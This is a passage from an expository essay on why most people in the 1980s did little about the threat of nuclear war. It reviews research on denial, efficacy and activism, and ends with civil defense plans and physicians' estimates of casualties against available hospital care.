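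Fiske warned her colleagues against false consensus, the tendency to assume that others share one's attitudes. Psychologists who studied nuclear war thought about it a great deal, so they could easily assume that everyone felt the same urgency and that the calm majority must be hiding it. She wrote that most citizens did not have nuclear war on their minds and did not believe that citizens could prevent it. She considered their inaction "not irrational" if they were right that citizens could not prevent a war.

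Low efficacy can also explain why people worried so little. Fuld and Nevin (1988), in *Why Doesn't Everyone Work to Prevent Nuclear War*, attribute the general lack of action to a sense that individual action doesn't matter. They add that people who see no difference between the results of acting and not acting may also fail to recognize real threats. Decision theory offers a reason, because information has practical use only if some choice depends on it. Someone who expects to do the same thing whether the risk of war is 1 percent or 10 percent gains nothing practical from knowing which it is, and can stop following the news without suppressing any fear. Fuld and Nevin conclude that teaching people about the nuclear threat will probably have little effect unless it also gives them a sense of personal efficacy.

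### Trust in deterrence

Deterrence is the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. People who trust it can expect to die in any nuclear war and still see no need to protest, because they believe the weapons prevent one. In a Gallup poll that Fiske cites, about half of adults called nuclear war very or fairly unlikely. Most Americans also supported a freeze only if it was mutual. Both results are compatible with trust in deterrence. A mutual freeze would have left each side with more than enough warheads to retaliate, so someone who trusted deterrence could tell a pollster they supported it without thinking it worth writing a letter.

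But people can think war unlikely for reasons other than deterrence. A preliminary survey by Hamilton and colleagues, which Fiske summarizes, sorted people by their stance toward nuclear war. "Romanticists" believed that human goodness would prevent it, and they reported little worry. "Deterrentists" reported some worry and gave war a moderate probability. "Altruistic fatalists" thought war was quite possible and could not be prevented, so they meant to do good in the meantime, and they were not very anxious either. "Hedonists" thought war was probable, so they wanted to enjoy themselves now. These people had different reasons for doing nothing, and an organizer who saw only their inaction could not have known which reason applied. Fiske does not report how many people took each stance.

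Confidence in deterrence explains inaction better in some periods than in others. The historian Paul Boyer, whose *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) covers 1963 to 1980, saw a "perception of diminished risk" in the 1960s. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article quotes that phrase but says it did not describe the 1980s. The people in Pittsburgh who put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three can't have trusted deterrence very much, though some may still have thought it safer than the alternatives.

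### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations differ most clearly over what would get an inactive person to act.

| Explanation | How the person sees nuclear war | What should lead to action |
|---|---|---|
| Numbing or suppressed despair | Terrible, but kept out of mind | Facing the fear or grief, even without new evidence that action works |
| Low efficacy | Terrible and possible, but beyond a citizen's control | Evidence that citizens can influence governments; stronger feeling alone should not help |
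| Trust in deterrence | Terrible, but unlikely while both sides can retaliate | A reason to think that deterrence may fail |

*The possibility of nuclear war*, a dissertation based on a fairly well-educated sample of Americans of various ages, reports the same link between worry and efficacy that was found among students. Lifton could take this link as a sign that people who feel powerless have numbed themselves, and Fuld and Nevin could take it as a sign that people who can act have a reason to pay attention. Surveys taken at one moment rarely settle which explanation is right.

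Denial is especially hard to test if a calm answer counts as evidence for it. Evidence favors denial only if it is more likely when people are in denial than when they are not. If 95 percent of people who are suppressing fear tell an interviewer that they seldom worry, and so do 95 percent of people who have no fear to suppress, then a psychologist who started out believing that half of all calm people were in denial should still believe that after a thousand calm interviews.

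The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz saw the difficulty and tried to get around it. Breznitz (1986), in *Hope and the Denial of Stress in the Nuclear Age*, describes denial as a series of defenses, each of which people fall back on when the one before it fails:

1. They deny that the danger concerns them.
2. They admit that it does, but deny that it is urgent.
3. They admit that it is urgent, but believe they will cope when it comes.
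4. They admit that they could not cope, but say that nothing they do would change anything.

Breznitz called the belief that citizens can't influence the outcome denial of responsibility, and thought that most of the world's enlightened citizens had come to hold it. But Fiske used the same belief as evidence of low efficacy. A person who says that her letter won't change anything may be making excuses or may be right, and calling it denial assumes that she is making excuses. To show that it was denial, Breznitz would have needed cases in which people kept the belief despite good evidence that citizens could influence the outcome.

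Breznitz offered two other signs of denial. Adolescents worried more than adults, and since adults had learned nothing reassuring about the world as they grew up, he reasoned that some active process must have reduced their worry. The children Escalona and Schwebel surveyed in the early 1960s were in their thirties or early forties by 1986, so they are the right group to consider. Their worry may have faded because the crises of those years passed, or because jobs and children took up their attention. Breznitz also noted that people overestimated the danger of nuclear power stations compared with that of large dams, and wondered whether they were displacing their fear of nuclear war onto the power stations. That is possible, but people may also fear radiation more than water for reasons unrelated to war.

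Instead of inferring denial from inaction, it is better to measure denial separately and check whether people who score high on it are less active. Rabow, Hernandez and Newcombe (1990), in *Nuclear Fears and Concerns among College Students*, gave a questionnaire that included a denial scale to 288 students in the United States, Britain and Sweden. Women scored lower on denial than men and reported more concern. However, a questionnaire records only what people can report, and Lifton was describing something outside awareness.

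*Psychological responses to nuclear war* (Grossmark, 1990) tested indirectly whether the idea of nuclear war numbs people. Grossmark randomly assigned New York college students to read one of five versions of an abstract poem that differed only in the title and its repetition in the text: "Nuclear War", "War", "Death", "Car Crash" or, for the control group, "Thoughts on life". If the idea of nuclear war numbs people, those who read the nuclear version should have remembered less of the poem or been less sure of their own mood. On the memory measure, all four groups with grim titles showed more numbing than the control group, so nuclear war had no distinctive effect. On the mood measure, the nuclear group showed more numbing than the "Death" and "Car Crash" groups but less than the "War" and control groups. Grossmark concluded that the results did not clearly support Lifton.

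A poem in a classroom is a poor substitute for decades of living with nuclear weapons, and Lifton could say that the students in all five groups were already numb when they arrived. His theory would then survive the result, but there would be no group of people without numbness to use as a comparison.

In an experiment on nuclear arms control, McClenney and colleagues gave participants messages that aroused fear, built up a sense of efficacy, or only supplied information. Men who received the frightening message were less likely to act than men who received either of the others, but among women the frightening message made action more likely. Low efficacy alone does not explain why fear moved women to act, and the simple idea that numbed people will act once they feel more does not fit the men. The researchers suggested that men learn a "macho" response to fear, which is plausible but needs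 its own test. *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a University of Connecticut dissertation on the same research, reports a statistical model that linked intentions to act directly to both denial and a sense of power over political events. Numbing and low efficacy may therefore both be part of the explanation, although a model that fits the data does not show that denial or a sense of power affects whether people act.

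The experiment did not test Macy's method, because frightening people is different from helping them talk about a fear they already have. Even people who accepted the idea of psychic numbing disagreed about whether to frighten audiences. Helen Caldicott, a pediatrician, toured the country describing what a warhead would do to the audience's own town. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article calls such speeches ineffective for numb listeners, who would only become more numb, and prefers Macy's approach. But it says that most workshop participants were already at least slightly active in the movement, and that it is speculating when it claims a workshop would help uninvolved people.

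A high rate of activism among Macy's participants would prove little, because the workshops attracted people who were already active. The workshops also combined two possible causes of activism. Participants expressed their grief and spent hours with people who shared it, which could have raised their collective efficacy. To separate the two, a researcher could recruit people who had never been active and randomly assign them to a despair workshop, an equally long and friendly meeting about how to influence Congress, or a waiting list. Over the following months, the workshop group should write more letters than the meeting group if Macy was right, and fewer if low efficacy was the main obstacle.

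### What one letter is worth

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article calls inaction "objectively irrational" and cites Caldicott, who asked why parents bother with their children's teeth if the children are not going to survive. But parents have a great deal of control over their children's teeth and almost none over a nuclear war, and most people thought their children would probably survive.

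Whether it was rational for one citizen to act depends on a product of three quantities:

*expected gain = chance that her action tips the outcome × resulting cut in the chance of war × loss if war comes*

Take the woman in Ohio who is thinking of spending half an hour on a letter to Congress. The following numbers are invented, except that the risk of war comes from the Pittsburgh survey. She thinks there is a one-in-three chance of nuclear war in her lifetime and that a freeze would lower it to one in four, a cut of one twelfth. She puts the chance that her letter makes the difference between a freeze and no freeze at 1 in 100 million. A war would cost her the 40 years she has left, or about 350,000 hours. Her expected gain is

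*1/100,000,000 × 1/12 × 350,000 hours ≈ 0.0003 hours*

or about one second of life in return for half an hour of work. If she cares only about herself, she should not write. The chance of tipping the outcome would have to be about 1 in 58,000 before she broke even. Counting her husband and two children as much as herself raises the gain to roughly four seconds, so even devotion to her family is not enough.

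The result changes if she cares about strangers. Suppose the war would kill 100 million people who each had 40 years left. The same letter is then worth about one second of life to each of them, or 3.3 years in total. Even if she values a stranger's hour at a thousandth of her own, the letter is still worth 29 hours to her. She should therefore write it unless the chance of making a difference is extraordinarily small.

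The weak point of this calculation is that nobody knew that chance. Fiske noted that informed people disagreed about whether citizen action could help prevent a war, and that some scholars thought public opinion rarely influenced foreign policy. If the chance is a thousand times smaller than the woman supposes, the expected gain to others is still 29 hours when she counts them equally with herself. But if the chance is zero, there is no expected gain, however many lives are at stake.

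Her letter could also do harm. If her neighbor is right that the new missiles prevent an attack, a freeze would make war more likely, and her letter would reduce other people's expected years of life.

The competing explanations for inaction correspond to different parts of the formula. A numb person does not feel the size of the loss, a person with low efficacy puts the chance of tipping the outcome near zero, and a person who trusts deterrence sees little or no benefit in the policy. Someone who accepts all the woman's numbers but weighs only their own interests will also stay home, even if none of these explanations applies.

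Breznitz thought that campaigners could not motivate many people with the hope of preventing a nuclear war. He compared the problem to selling life insurance, which people buy because it makes them feel better now. In his view, people would work against nuclear war if doing so was part of being a better person today. The woman in Ohio would then only need to find writing her letter satisfying enough to spend half an hour on it, and she would get that satisfaction whether or not the letter changed anything.

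## Which beliefs separated activists from everyone else

A small minority of Americans wrote letters, signed petitions and joined antinuclear groups, and psychologists in the 1980s studied how they differed from everyone else. Fiske concluded that activists had nuclear war on their minds and believed they could influence politics. Most other studies also found that activists were more concerned about nuclear war. The evidence on belief in political influence is less consistent, and people's opinions about nuclear policy often predicted activism better. It is also unclear whether activists held this belief before they became active or developed it afterwards.

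### Activists and survivalists

Tyler and McGraw (1983) compared antinuclear activists with survivalists, people who prepare for a nuclear war by building shelters, storing food and water, or planning their family's evacuation. Fiske combined their results with those of several other studies:

| | Antinuclear activists | Survivalists | Most adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can citizens prevent a nuclear war? | Yes | No | No |
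| Could they survive one? | No | Yes | No |
| Do they worry about it? | More than most, in some studies | Little | Seldom |

Most adults shared the activists' belief that people could not survive a nuclear war and the survivalists' belief that people could not prevent one, so they had no reason to dig a shelter or write to Congress.

Survivalists thought nuclear war relatively probable, and in some studies activists did too. Convincing an audience that war is likely may therefore lead some of them to store food rather than campaign against it. Activists thought that governments created the risk but that citizens could and should prevent a war, while survivalists blamed historical forces.

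The survivalists' calm fits Kim Witte's theory that people who trust a precaution don't need to fight their fear. But nobody surveyed them before they built their shelters, so they may already have been calm.

Survivalists felt they had little control over their lives in general, although they had taken more precautions than almost anyone. Activists felt they had a good deal of control. Psychologists call the belief that you control your own life an internal locus of control, and it predicts activism poorly. *Examination of psychological variables related to nuclear attitudes and nuclear activism*, a dissertation based on questionnaires from 143 women and 90 men, found no significant correlation between internal locus of control and nuclear activism. A 1983 review by Klandermans covered 30 studies of locus of control and various kinds of political action. Nineteen found no relationship, five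 found the expected one, four found the opposite, and two had contradictory results.

### Influence over government and influence over nuclear war

Most research on antinuclear activism measured some version of political efficacy, a narrower belief than locus of control. Of the three links between a citizen's action and a lower risk of war, these studies mainly tested the second, *our action moves governments*. The usual questionnaire consisted of five statements that Campbell and colleagues wrote to predict participation in the 1952 presidential election. One of them was that public officials don't care much what people like the respondent think.

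*Perceptions of efficacy and socio-political activism* (Schatz, 1991) collected results on political efficacy and activism against nuclear weapons. Tyler and McGraw measured political efficacy with four statements and found that people with more of it were more active. Watanabe and Milburn (1988) found the same, but with only one statement. Locatelli and Holt (1986) used five statements and found a relationship in a pilot study but not in their main study. Fox and Schofield (1989) found no relationship.

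Small studies of a modest relationship often produce conflicting results like these. The usual measure of a relationship is the correlation, *r*, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly. If the true correlation between efficacy and activism is 0.3, about 86 percent of studies with 100 participants will produce a statistically significant result, compared with fewer than 40 percent of studies with 32.

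Schatz offered a different explanation, based on what psychologists call the principle of compatibility. A belief predicts behavior best when the two are equally specific. For example, people's attitude toward going to church is a better predictor of whether they go than their attitude toward religion. Similarly, someone may feel able to influence the government on school budgets but powerless to influence it on missiles. That person would score high in efficacy on a general questionnaire, so their score would fail to predict that they stay home from an antinuclear rally.

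Studies that asked specifically about nuclear war found a somewhat clearer link between efficacy and activism. Schatz cites eight that measured nuclear efficacy, the belief that one's actions can reduce the threat of nuclear war. Five found that it was associated with activism, two found an association only for some kinds of action, and one found none. Among the people Tyler and McGraw studied, activism was more closely associated with the belief that nuclear war is preventable than with general political efficacy.

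Schatz then tested the principle on 390 psychology students at the University of Massachusetts. A third of them answered questions about action on nuclear war, and the others about the environment or the university's budget. Some students rated statements about influencing government in general, and others rated statements about influencing the issue they were asked about. He also varied whether the statements were personal ("I can influence government policies") or impersonal ("It is possible to influence government policies"). The students then reported how often in the past six months they had done each of 16 things, such as signing a petition or going to a demonstration.

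Among the 130 students in the nuclear war group, those who believed that they themselves could reduce the threat were more active. This belief predicted activism better than the belief that they could influence the government. When the statements were about citizens in general, the belief about reducing the nuclear threat predicted activism no better than the belief about influencing the government. A student could therefore believe that citizens can reduce the threat of nuclear war without being noticeably more active than other students.

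Students also found the impersonal claim easier to accept. Those who rated statements about government in general gave, on average, 3.90 out of 5 to the idea that it is possible to influence government and 3.30 to the idea that they could do so themselves. The woman in Ohio may likewise believe that many letters would change votes but that hers would not.

The nuclear results are based on very little activism. The students averaged 1.38 on a six-point scale whose lowest point was "never", and each combination of statements had only 32 to 34 students. A few unusually active students could have produced much of the pattern.

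According to Schatz, Kanofsky (1990) found that antinuclear behavior correlated almost equally with individual efficacy, or belief in one's own influence (0.31), and collective efficacy, or belief in what people can do together (0.29). Collective efficacy might be expected to matter more, because antinuclear campaigns usually appeal to joint action. A correlation of 0.31 is modest. If efficacy and activism scores both followed a bell curve, about 60 percent of people in the upper half for efficacy would also be in the upper half for activism, compared with about 40 percent of those in the lower half for efficacy.

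Kanofsky's two beliefs, individual and collective efficacy, also correlated with each other at 0.77, so people who had one usually had the other. Individual efficacy alone accounted for 9.6 percent of the variation in activism, and adding collective efficacy raised this only to about 10.3 percent. Schatz suspected that people who agree that "I" can have an impact are already picturing themselves acting with others. If so, the questions did not really separate the two beliefs.

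### Skill, and whether the policy would work

The first link, *I can act*, received less attention, and the results conflict. *Determinants and Distinguishing Variables of Pro-Disarmament Behavior and Responsible Environmental Behavior* reports a survey of 140 adults about the arms race and another 140 about the environment. Environmental activists differed from inactive people in how skilled they thought they were, but peace activists did not. Peace activists differed from inactive people in whether they thought particular tactics were effective. They did not differ in their belief in collective control, and that finding is hard to reconcile with Kanofsky's result.

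Skill may have made no difference because peace activism seldom required much of it. Nearly everyone knows how to sign a petition, so confidence in doing it can't explain why some people sign and others don't. Similarly, in the health experiments that Bigsby and Albarracín pooled, telling people they could carry out an easy action did not make a fear appeal work better.

Wolf, Gregory and Stephan (1986) reached a more favorable conclusion about the first link. They used protection motivation theory to predict whether people intended to take part in antinuclear activities. According to Fiske, people who intended to act felt personally capable in politics and believed that political action works. They also tended to believe that nuclear war would be severe and was likely. Fiske calls the correlation between efficacy and intention substantial by the standards of social science, but she gives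 no figure.

Wolf and colleagues predicted intentions, and people often don't do what they intend. McClenney and colleagues did find that participants who said they intended to act on nuclear arms control were more likely to do so. But a belief that predicts intentions well may predict behavior less well.

Researchers measured the third link, *the policy reduces the danger*, least of all. Tyler and McGraw's question about whether nuclear war is preventable covers the whole chain. A person who answers no may think that Congress ignores letters, or that Congress would listen but a freeze would not make war less likely. People with these two views need different arguments but give the same answer.

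*Attitudes Toward Nuclear Disarmament and Antinuclear Activism* (Darland, 1985) comes closest to measuring the third link. Darland compared 34 activists in East Lansing, Michigan, with 59 non-activists. Most of the activists belonged to local antinuclear groups or had worked on the freeze petition drive, and most of the non-activists were students in a course on social movements. Of her 12 scales, the one measuring disagreement with the government's nuclear policy had the highest correlation with activism, 0.74. It included statements that more nuclear weapons made the United States less safe and that building them encouraged the Soviet Union to do the same.

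People who think new weapons increase the danger have a reason to want a halt. But the scale also covered trust in the Reagan administration, trust in the Soviet Union and cuts to social programs. It included a statement that enough demonstrators could stop the arms race, which is about the second link. Darland grouped the statements by statistically analyzing which answers went together, and she acknowledged that she had too few participants to justify this. Her result shows that activists disagreed with nuclear policy as a whole, but not how much of their activism came from believing a freeze would make them safer.

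### Worry, politics, duty and friends

Darland's study is useful for comparing efficacy with other beliefs because she measured many of them in the same people. Her activism score combined what people had done with what they were willing to do. These are some of the correlations:

| What Darland measured | Correlation with activism |
|---|---|
| Disagreement with nuclear policy | 0.74 |
| Concern about nuclear war | 0.73 |
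| Perceived likelihood of nuclear war | 0.66 |
| Conventional political participation | 0.65 |
| Emotional response to nuclear war | 0.61 |
| Severity of nuclear war | 0.57 |
| Efficacy | 0.50 |

All these correlations are probably higher than they would be in the general population. Darland sought out activists, who made up more than a third of her sample, and comparing committed people with mostly inactive ones exaggerates how closely beliefs and activism are related. The activists were also nine years older on average than the other group and had about two more years of education.

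Worry correlated more strongly with activism than efficacy did, and this order is more informative than the size of the correlations. But the way activism and concern were measured inflates the correlation for worry. Six of the 15 activism items were about becoming informed and discussing the issue, and one of the concern questions was about how often the person thought about nuclear war. Someone who reads about nuclear weapons every week will score high on both. The scales also overlapped so much that Darland could treat 11 of them as measures of a single underlying attitude, so it is difficult to say how much any one of them contributed.

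Activists reported stronger emotional reactions than other respondents on every question except the one about depression and helplessness, on which the groups did not differ. Fiske's review includes studies in which activists felt more worry, anger and outrage but less hopelessness. In the survey by Hamilton and colleagues that sorted people by their stance toward nuclear war, those who favored disarmament thought and worried about such a war most.

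Activists were therefore often both afraid and somewhat hopeful that they could do something about the threat, as Witte's theory predicts. But the same pattern would appear if fear and hope each made people a little more active regardless of the other. To support Witte's theory, researchers would have to show that fear is much more strongly linked to activism among people with high efficacy than among people with low efficacy.

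Political views predicted activism at least as well as efficacy did. In Schatz's nuclear war group, liberalism correlated with antinuclear activism at 0.42, higher than either of Kanofsky's figures for efficacy, although the two studies used different people. In Fiske's review, three studies found activists more likely to be liberals or Democrats and two did not. The dissertation on 233 people found that antinuclear attitudes correlated strongly with activism, and that people who knew more about nuclear weapons were more active whatever their attitudes.

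*The Correlates of Antinuclear Activism* (2000) compared attitudes and efficacy more directly. It tested psychologist Icek Ajzen's theory that people's intentions depend on their attitude toward an action, whether they think others want them to do it, and whether they feel able to do it (efficacy). Participants filled in questionnaires about all three and then had several opportunities to take antinuclear action, so the study did not rely on their memory of what they had done. Attitude predicted both intentions and behavior, while efficacy and perceived support from others predicted neither.

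This result is evidence against the importance of efficacy, but perhaps weaker evidence than it seems. People may like the idea of signing a petition partly because they think petitions work. Their attitude score would then already include some of their belief in efficacy, so efficacy would add little to a statistical model that holds attitude constant.

People who believe they can influence politics still have no reason to protest against a policy they like. In a study of willingness to protest in general, Marsh (1977) found that the people most willing combined high political efficacy with low trust in government. Those who felt influential and trusted the government were content to leave things as they were. Darland included questions about political trust but discarded them because several participants skipped them or objected to the choices.

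A sense of duty might move people who doubt that they will succeed. Moral responsibility distinguished peace activists from inactive people in the survey of 140 adults, and Tyler and McGraw's activists thought citizens ought to prevent nuclear war. But people who feel obliged to act often also think action will work. An early paper by McClenney and Allbright combined the two beliefs in one "power" scale, so, as Schatz points out, nobody can tell from it whether efficacy would have predicted anything by itself.

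One of Darland's statements did separate duty from success, saying that one sometimes ought to support a cause "even if the probability of success is small". But she scored it together with statements about avoiding cigarettes and worrying about people in other countries, so we can learn almost nothing about duty from the combined scale's correlation of 0.47 with activism.

In four of the studies that Fiske reviewed, activists also reported more support for what they did from family, friends or other people important to them. Social influence distinguished peace activists in the survey of 140 adults as well, but perceived support made no difference in the test of Ajzen's theory. Questions about approval can't show how many activists joined because someone they knew asked them. A friend who approves of the freeze may never suggest going to a meeting, while a neighbor with no strong opinion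 may invite someone because they need company for the drive.

Many activists were also used to politics. In Darland's study, conventional political participation correlated with activism at 0.65, and the dissertation on 233 people found that nuclear activists tended to be active on other issues too. Without the arms race, some of those who campaigned against nuclear weapons in 1982 would probably have campaigned about something else.

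### Whether efficacy came first

Fiske thought a stronger sense of efficacy might lead inactive people to act. That would follow if efficacy caused activism, but taking part in a campaign can also make people feel more effective. The woman in Ohio might write her letter with little hope, get a reply from her representative, and then find fifty of her neighbors at a freeze meeting. A psychologist who surveyed her a month later would find an activist with high efficacy, though she had gained it after she began to act.

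An invented example shows how such a survey could mislead. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 adults in a town believe they can help prevent nuclear war, and that this belief has no effect on who joins the local freeze group. Fifty people join, ten of whom already hold the belief. Taking part then convinces half of the other 40, so 30 of the 50 members hold the belief, or 60 percent, compared with 20 percent of everyone else. In the survey, activists would be three times as likely to hold the belief, even though it had not led anyone to join.

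People who leave the campaign would strengthen the link between activism and efficacy. A member who decides the campaign is hopeless may stop coming, and researchers will count her in their next survey as inactive and low in efficacy.

Most of the studies can't rule out that activism shaped the beliefs. Darland's activists were already active when they described their beliefs, and some belonged to organizations that worked on many causes. Schatz asked students about their current beliefs and their actions over the previous six months, so the behavior he was trying to predict had happened before he measured the beliefs. He acknowledged that his results did not show how to give people a sense of efficacy.

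Schatz's students are also a poor substitute for the public of 1982. By the time he finished in 1991, nuclear war was no longer a prominent issue for most people. Antinuclear activism correlated more strongly with age (0.57) than with liberalism. Schatz thought the younger students had grown up when the issue was less prominent. If so, some of the differences in activism came from when people first heard about the arms race. Like most researchers in the field, he also relied on what people said they had done, and students who think they ought to have signed a petition may wrongly remember signing one.

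Two studies used the right order, measuring beliefs before behavior. According to Schatz, Lee and Schofield (1989) measured efficacy and then recorded whether people signed a petition for disarmament by both superpowers. Nuclear efficacy predicted who signed, but general political efficacy did not. In the test of Ajzen's theory, efficacy did not predict behavior once the model included attitude. Earlier campaigning could also explain Lee and Schofield's result, since it may have made people both more confident and more likely to sign another petition.

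An experiment can remove that problem by randomly assigning who hears that action works. McClenney and colleagues tested a message meant to raise people's sense of efficacy, but they do not mention any advantage over plain information in their summary of the findings. The message may have failed to change people's beliefs, or changed them without making people more active. One message in one experiment is too little evidence to show that efficacy doesn't matter, but this is the most direct test in this literature, and it does not support the idea that efficacy causes activism.

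A panel study, in which researchers return to the same people, could test both directions at once. It would need to measure efficacy and activism at two times, say a year apart, and estimate two equations:

*activism in year 2 = a + b × efficacy in year 1 + c × activism in year 1*

*efficacy in year 2 = d + e × activism in year 1 + f × efficacy in year 1*

If *b* is positive, people who believed in their influence became more active than others who started out equally active. If *e* is positive, active people gained more confidence than others who started out equally confident. Both could be true. Differences in how active people were at the start can no longer mislead the researchers, but something else that changed during the year could, such as a friend joining the campaign.

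Later researchers have been slow to build on this work. Kause and colleagues recommend that researchers use validated measures instead of writing new questions for each study. Without shared measures, researchers cannot easily tell whether two studies reached different findings about efficacy or only measured it differently.

A campaign's strategy should depend on which explanation is right. If a sense of efficacy leads people to activism, organizers should show people that letters and petitions work before asking them for anything. If activism produces efficacy, organizers can start with a request that requires little confidence, such as a signature, and expect confidence to grow as people take part. If an interest in politics produces both, organizers may recruit more people at union halls, churches and party meetings, where people are already active, than by trying to convince everyone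 else that their letters matter.

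## Civil defense and the physicians who said medicine could not help

In the early 1980s the American and British governments explained how people might survive a nuclear war, while physicians' groups warned that doctors could do almost nothing for the injured. Both addressed the same fear, but the governments recommended evacuation and shelter, while the physicians recommended political action to prevent the war. Scientists had also tried to turn fear of nuclear weapons into political action in the years after Hiroshima, and Boyer (1998) argues in *Fallout* that they ended up feeding the arms race.

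### The atomic scientists' fear campaign

Many scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb wanted an international authority to control atomic energy. In 1946 they backed the Acheson-Lilienthal plan to create one and expected fear to win it public support. The chemist Harold Urey began a *Collier's* article that January with "I write this to frighten you." A 1947 article in *Reader's Digest* described an imaginary atomic explosion that spread radioactivity over New York and left 389,101 people dead or missing. Time's *World War III Preview* called *One World or None*, a one-dollar book by scientists and other experts, a "calm, hair-raising warning."

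Some contemporaries doubted the method. The physicist Niels Bohr wanted to emphasize what nations could gain by cooperating. The critic Lewis Mumford thought that as the scientists shouted louder, people heard them less.

Washington and Moscow never agreed on international control, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb. In January 1950 President Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb, with overwhelming public support. He also set up a federal civil defense agency that year. Boyer argues that the terror the scientists had cultivated now led Americans to want more and bigger weapons. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had been prominent in the campaign, similarly wrote in 1951 that the scientists had left the public "half-educated", because people had learned how terrible the bomb was but not that negotiation was the best way to escape it.

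The order of events doesn't prove that the campaign caused the change. The Soviet test and the arrest of an atomic spy would have increased support for new weapons even if Urey had not tried to frighten anyone, and Boyer himself says that outside events helped to end the scientists' influence. It is safer to conclude that the scientists could frighten people but could not ensure that frightened people kept supporting the policy they wanted. When Americans stopped believing that the Soviet Union would accept international control, their fear of the bomb became a reason to build more bombs.

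### What governments promised around 1980

Reagan announced in October 1981 that he would devote more resources to civil defense, the government's plans to protect civilians in war. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) described the program in a March 1982 paper included in the Congressional Research Service's *Civil Defense and the Effects of Nuclear War* (1982). The program's main element was crisis relocation. If war seemed near, about 145 million people would leave the larger cities and the areas around important military bases over several days. They would take shelter in the countryside, where fallout would be the main danger.

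FEMA expected 40 percent of Americans to survive a large Soviet attack under the existing arrangements, and hoped to double that figure. It asked Congress for $252 million for the first year, or about $1.10 per person. It planned to print evacuation maps and instructions in local telephone directories.

The plan depended on several days of warning. FEMA considered a surprise attack highly unlikely, partly because the Soviet Union would have to evacuate its own cities first. It also claimed civil defense would make war less likely because Soviet leaders would see that an attack would leave their country worse off than the United States.

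Critics concentrated on the practical details. The Center for Defense Information's *President Reagan's Civil Defense Program* (1982) put the program's cost at $4.2 billion over seven years and warned that it could exceed $10 billion. FEMA wanted about four million essential workers to commute from the countryside to keep industries running in the target areas. Evacuees without a place in an existing building would have to make shelters from earth and small trees or doors. Two thousand such shelters, enough for 10,000 people, could require 300,000 to 500,000 logs. An attack during the evacuation might kill more people than if everyone had stayed at home. Time's *Dig a Hole* said many of FEMA's ideas seemed "starkly irrational."

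T. K. Jones, a Pentagon official, gave the critics their best-known example. According to Boyer, Jones assured people that everyone would make it through a nuclear war if there were enough shovels. Earth does block some radiation, so the remark had some basis in physics. But FEMA's own paper did not claim that everyone would survive.

In Britain, the Home Office's booklet *Protect and Survive* (1980) told families how to make their homes as safe as possible. Officials did not at first plan to circulate it generally in peacetime. According to Hansard (1980), the record of parliamentary debates, Home Secretary William Whitelaw said in February 1980 that the government had printed 2,250 copies and sent most of them to departments, local authorities, and police and fire chiefs. The public could get the booklet later that year. It showed householders how to build a refuge by leaning doors against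 a wall and piling suitcases and cushions around them, and told them to whitewash their windows. History Today's *How Not to Prepare for Nuclear War* (2020) compares the refuge to a children's sofa den and says the booklet opened the government's plans to ridicule. Bolsover's *Civil Defence* (1982), a pamphlet for the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, called civil defense a confidence trick and said the only true defense was to get rid of the weapons.

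### One bomb on one city

American doctors had once supported civil defense. Around 1950 the American Medical Association helped train physicians for atomic war, and medical leaders told doctors to assure the public that they could cope. The staff of New York City's hospital commissioner drew up a supply list for each emergency medical center that included a lantern, six sheets and pillowcases, and a pint of whiskey.

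Fallout from hydrogen bomb tests made some doctors more skeptical. In 1961 the Boston cardiologist Bernard Lown founded Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR), and in 1962 the group published a series of articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* about a limited attack on Boston. According to Boyer's summary, the attack would kill a million people outright and another million through injuries and delayed effects. Of the area's 6,560 physicians, 4,850 would die at once and only 640 would be unhurt. If each of these worked 16 hours a day and spent 15 minutes on each patient, they could see

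*640 physicians × 64 patients a day = 40,960 patients a day*

At that rate they would need 24 days to see a million patients once. The articles gave a similar figure of about three weeks.

PSR faded after the 1963 treaty that banned atmospheric nuclear tests, and revived in the late 1970s. In 1980 Lown and the Soviet cardiologist Yevgeny Chazov founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which brought together doctors from both sides of the Cold War. Physicians' talks and articles now followed a set pattern. They described a bomb exploding over a particular city, estimated the injuries, and compared them with the hospital beds and doctors available.

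The British Medical Association (BMA) published such an assessment in March 1983. An editorial in its journal, *Doctors and the bomb* (1983), gives the figures for a one-megaton bomb over London in daytime. The bomb would leave 650,000 people with major burns. England and Wales had 136,000 acute hospital beds, so even if every hospital survived and every patient already there went home, there would be

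*650,000 burn patients ÷ 136,000 beds ≈ 4.8 patients for each bed*

Treating burn patients in turn would not help. *Medical Supply and Demand in a Post-Nuclear-War World* (Abrams, 1986) reports that patients in one American military burn unit stayed an average of 60.8 days. If London's burn patients stayed as long, the last of them would wait more than seven months for a bed. But severe burns need treatment within hours. In a study the paper cites, 63 percent of severely burned patients died when they reached the hospital two hours after injury, and 88 percent died when treatment began after 6 to 23 hours.

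Even a quarter as many burn patients would fill every acute bed in England and Wales, most of which were not in burn units, so the London result does not depend on a precise casualty estimate. The BMA's report also considered an attack on the whole country, which most experts expected to involve about 200 megatons. Such an attack would injure millions of people and leave few hospitals working.

Abrams, a radiologist at Stanford, did the same calculation for the United States. He started with FEMA's own estimates of casualties, so the government could hardly accuse him of exaggerating them:

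1. Of 93 million survivors, 32 million would be injured, and 5.3 million of these would have severe burns.
2. About 60 percent of the severe cases would have burns over less than a fifth of the body. Leaving them out gives 2.12 million people in critical need of a burn bed.
3. The country had 1,346 burn beds, or one for about every 1,600 of these patients, and nearly all were in large cities that the attack would probably destroy.

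Abrams assumed that no urban hospital would be usable, which would leave 273,000 beds of any kind. This may be too pessimistic, but there would be too few beds even if all of the country's 1.14 million nonpsychiatric beds remained. There would be almost two critically burned patients for each bed, and millions of other people would also need one.

The physicians concluded that only prevention could work. In April 1982 the American College of Physicians (1982) declared that adequate medical preparedness for nuclear war was impossible. Forrow and Blair (1998) quote a 1987 World Health Organization report that called prevention the only approach to treating the health effects. British officials had admitted part of this in 1958, when a government booklet said there would be far more injured people than even an expanded hospital service could handle, according to the Wellcome Collection.

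### The hospitals that refused to set aside beds

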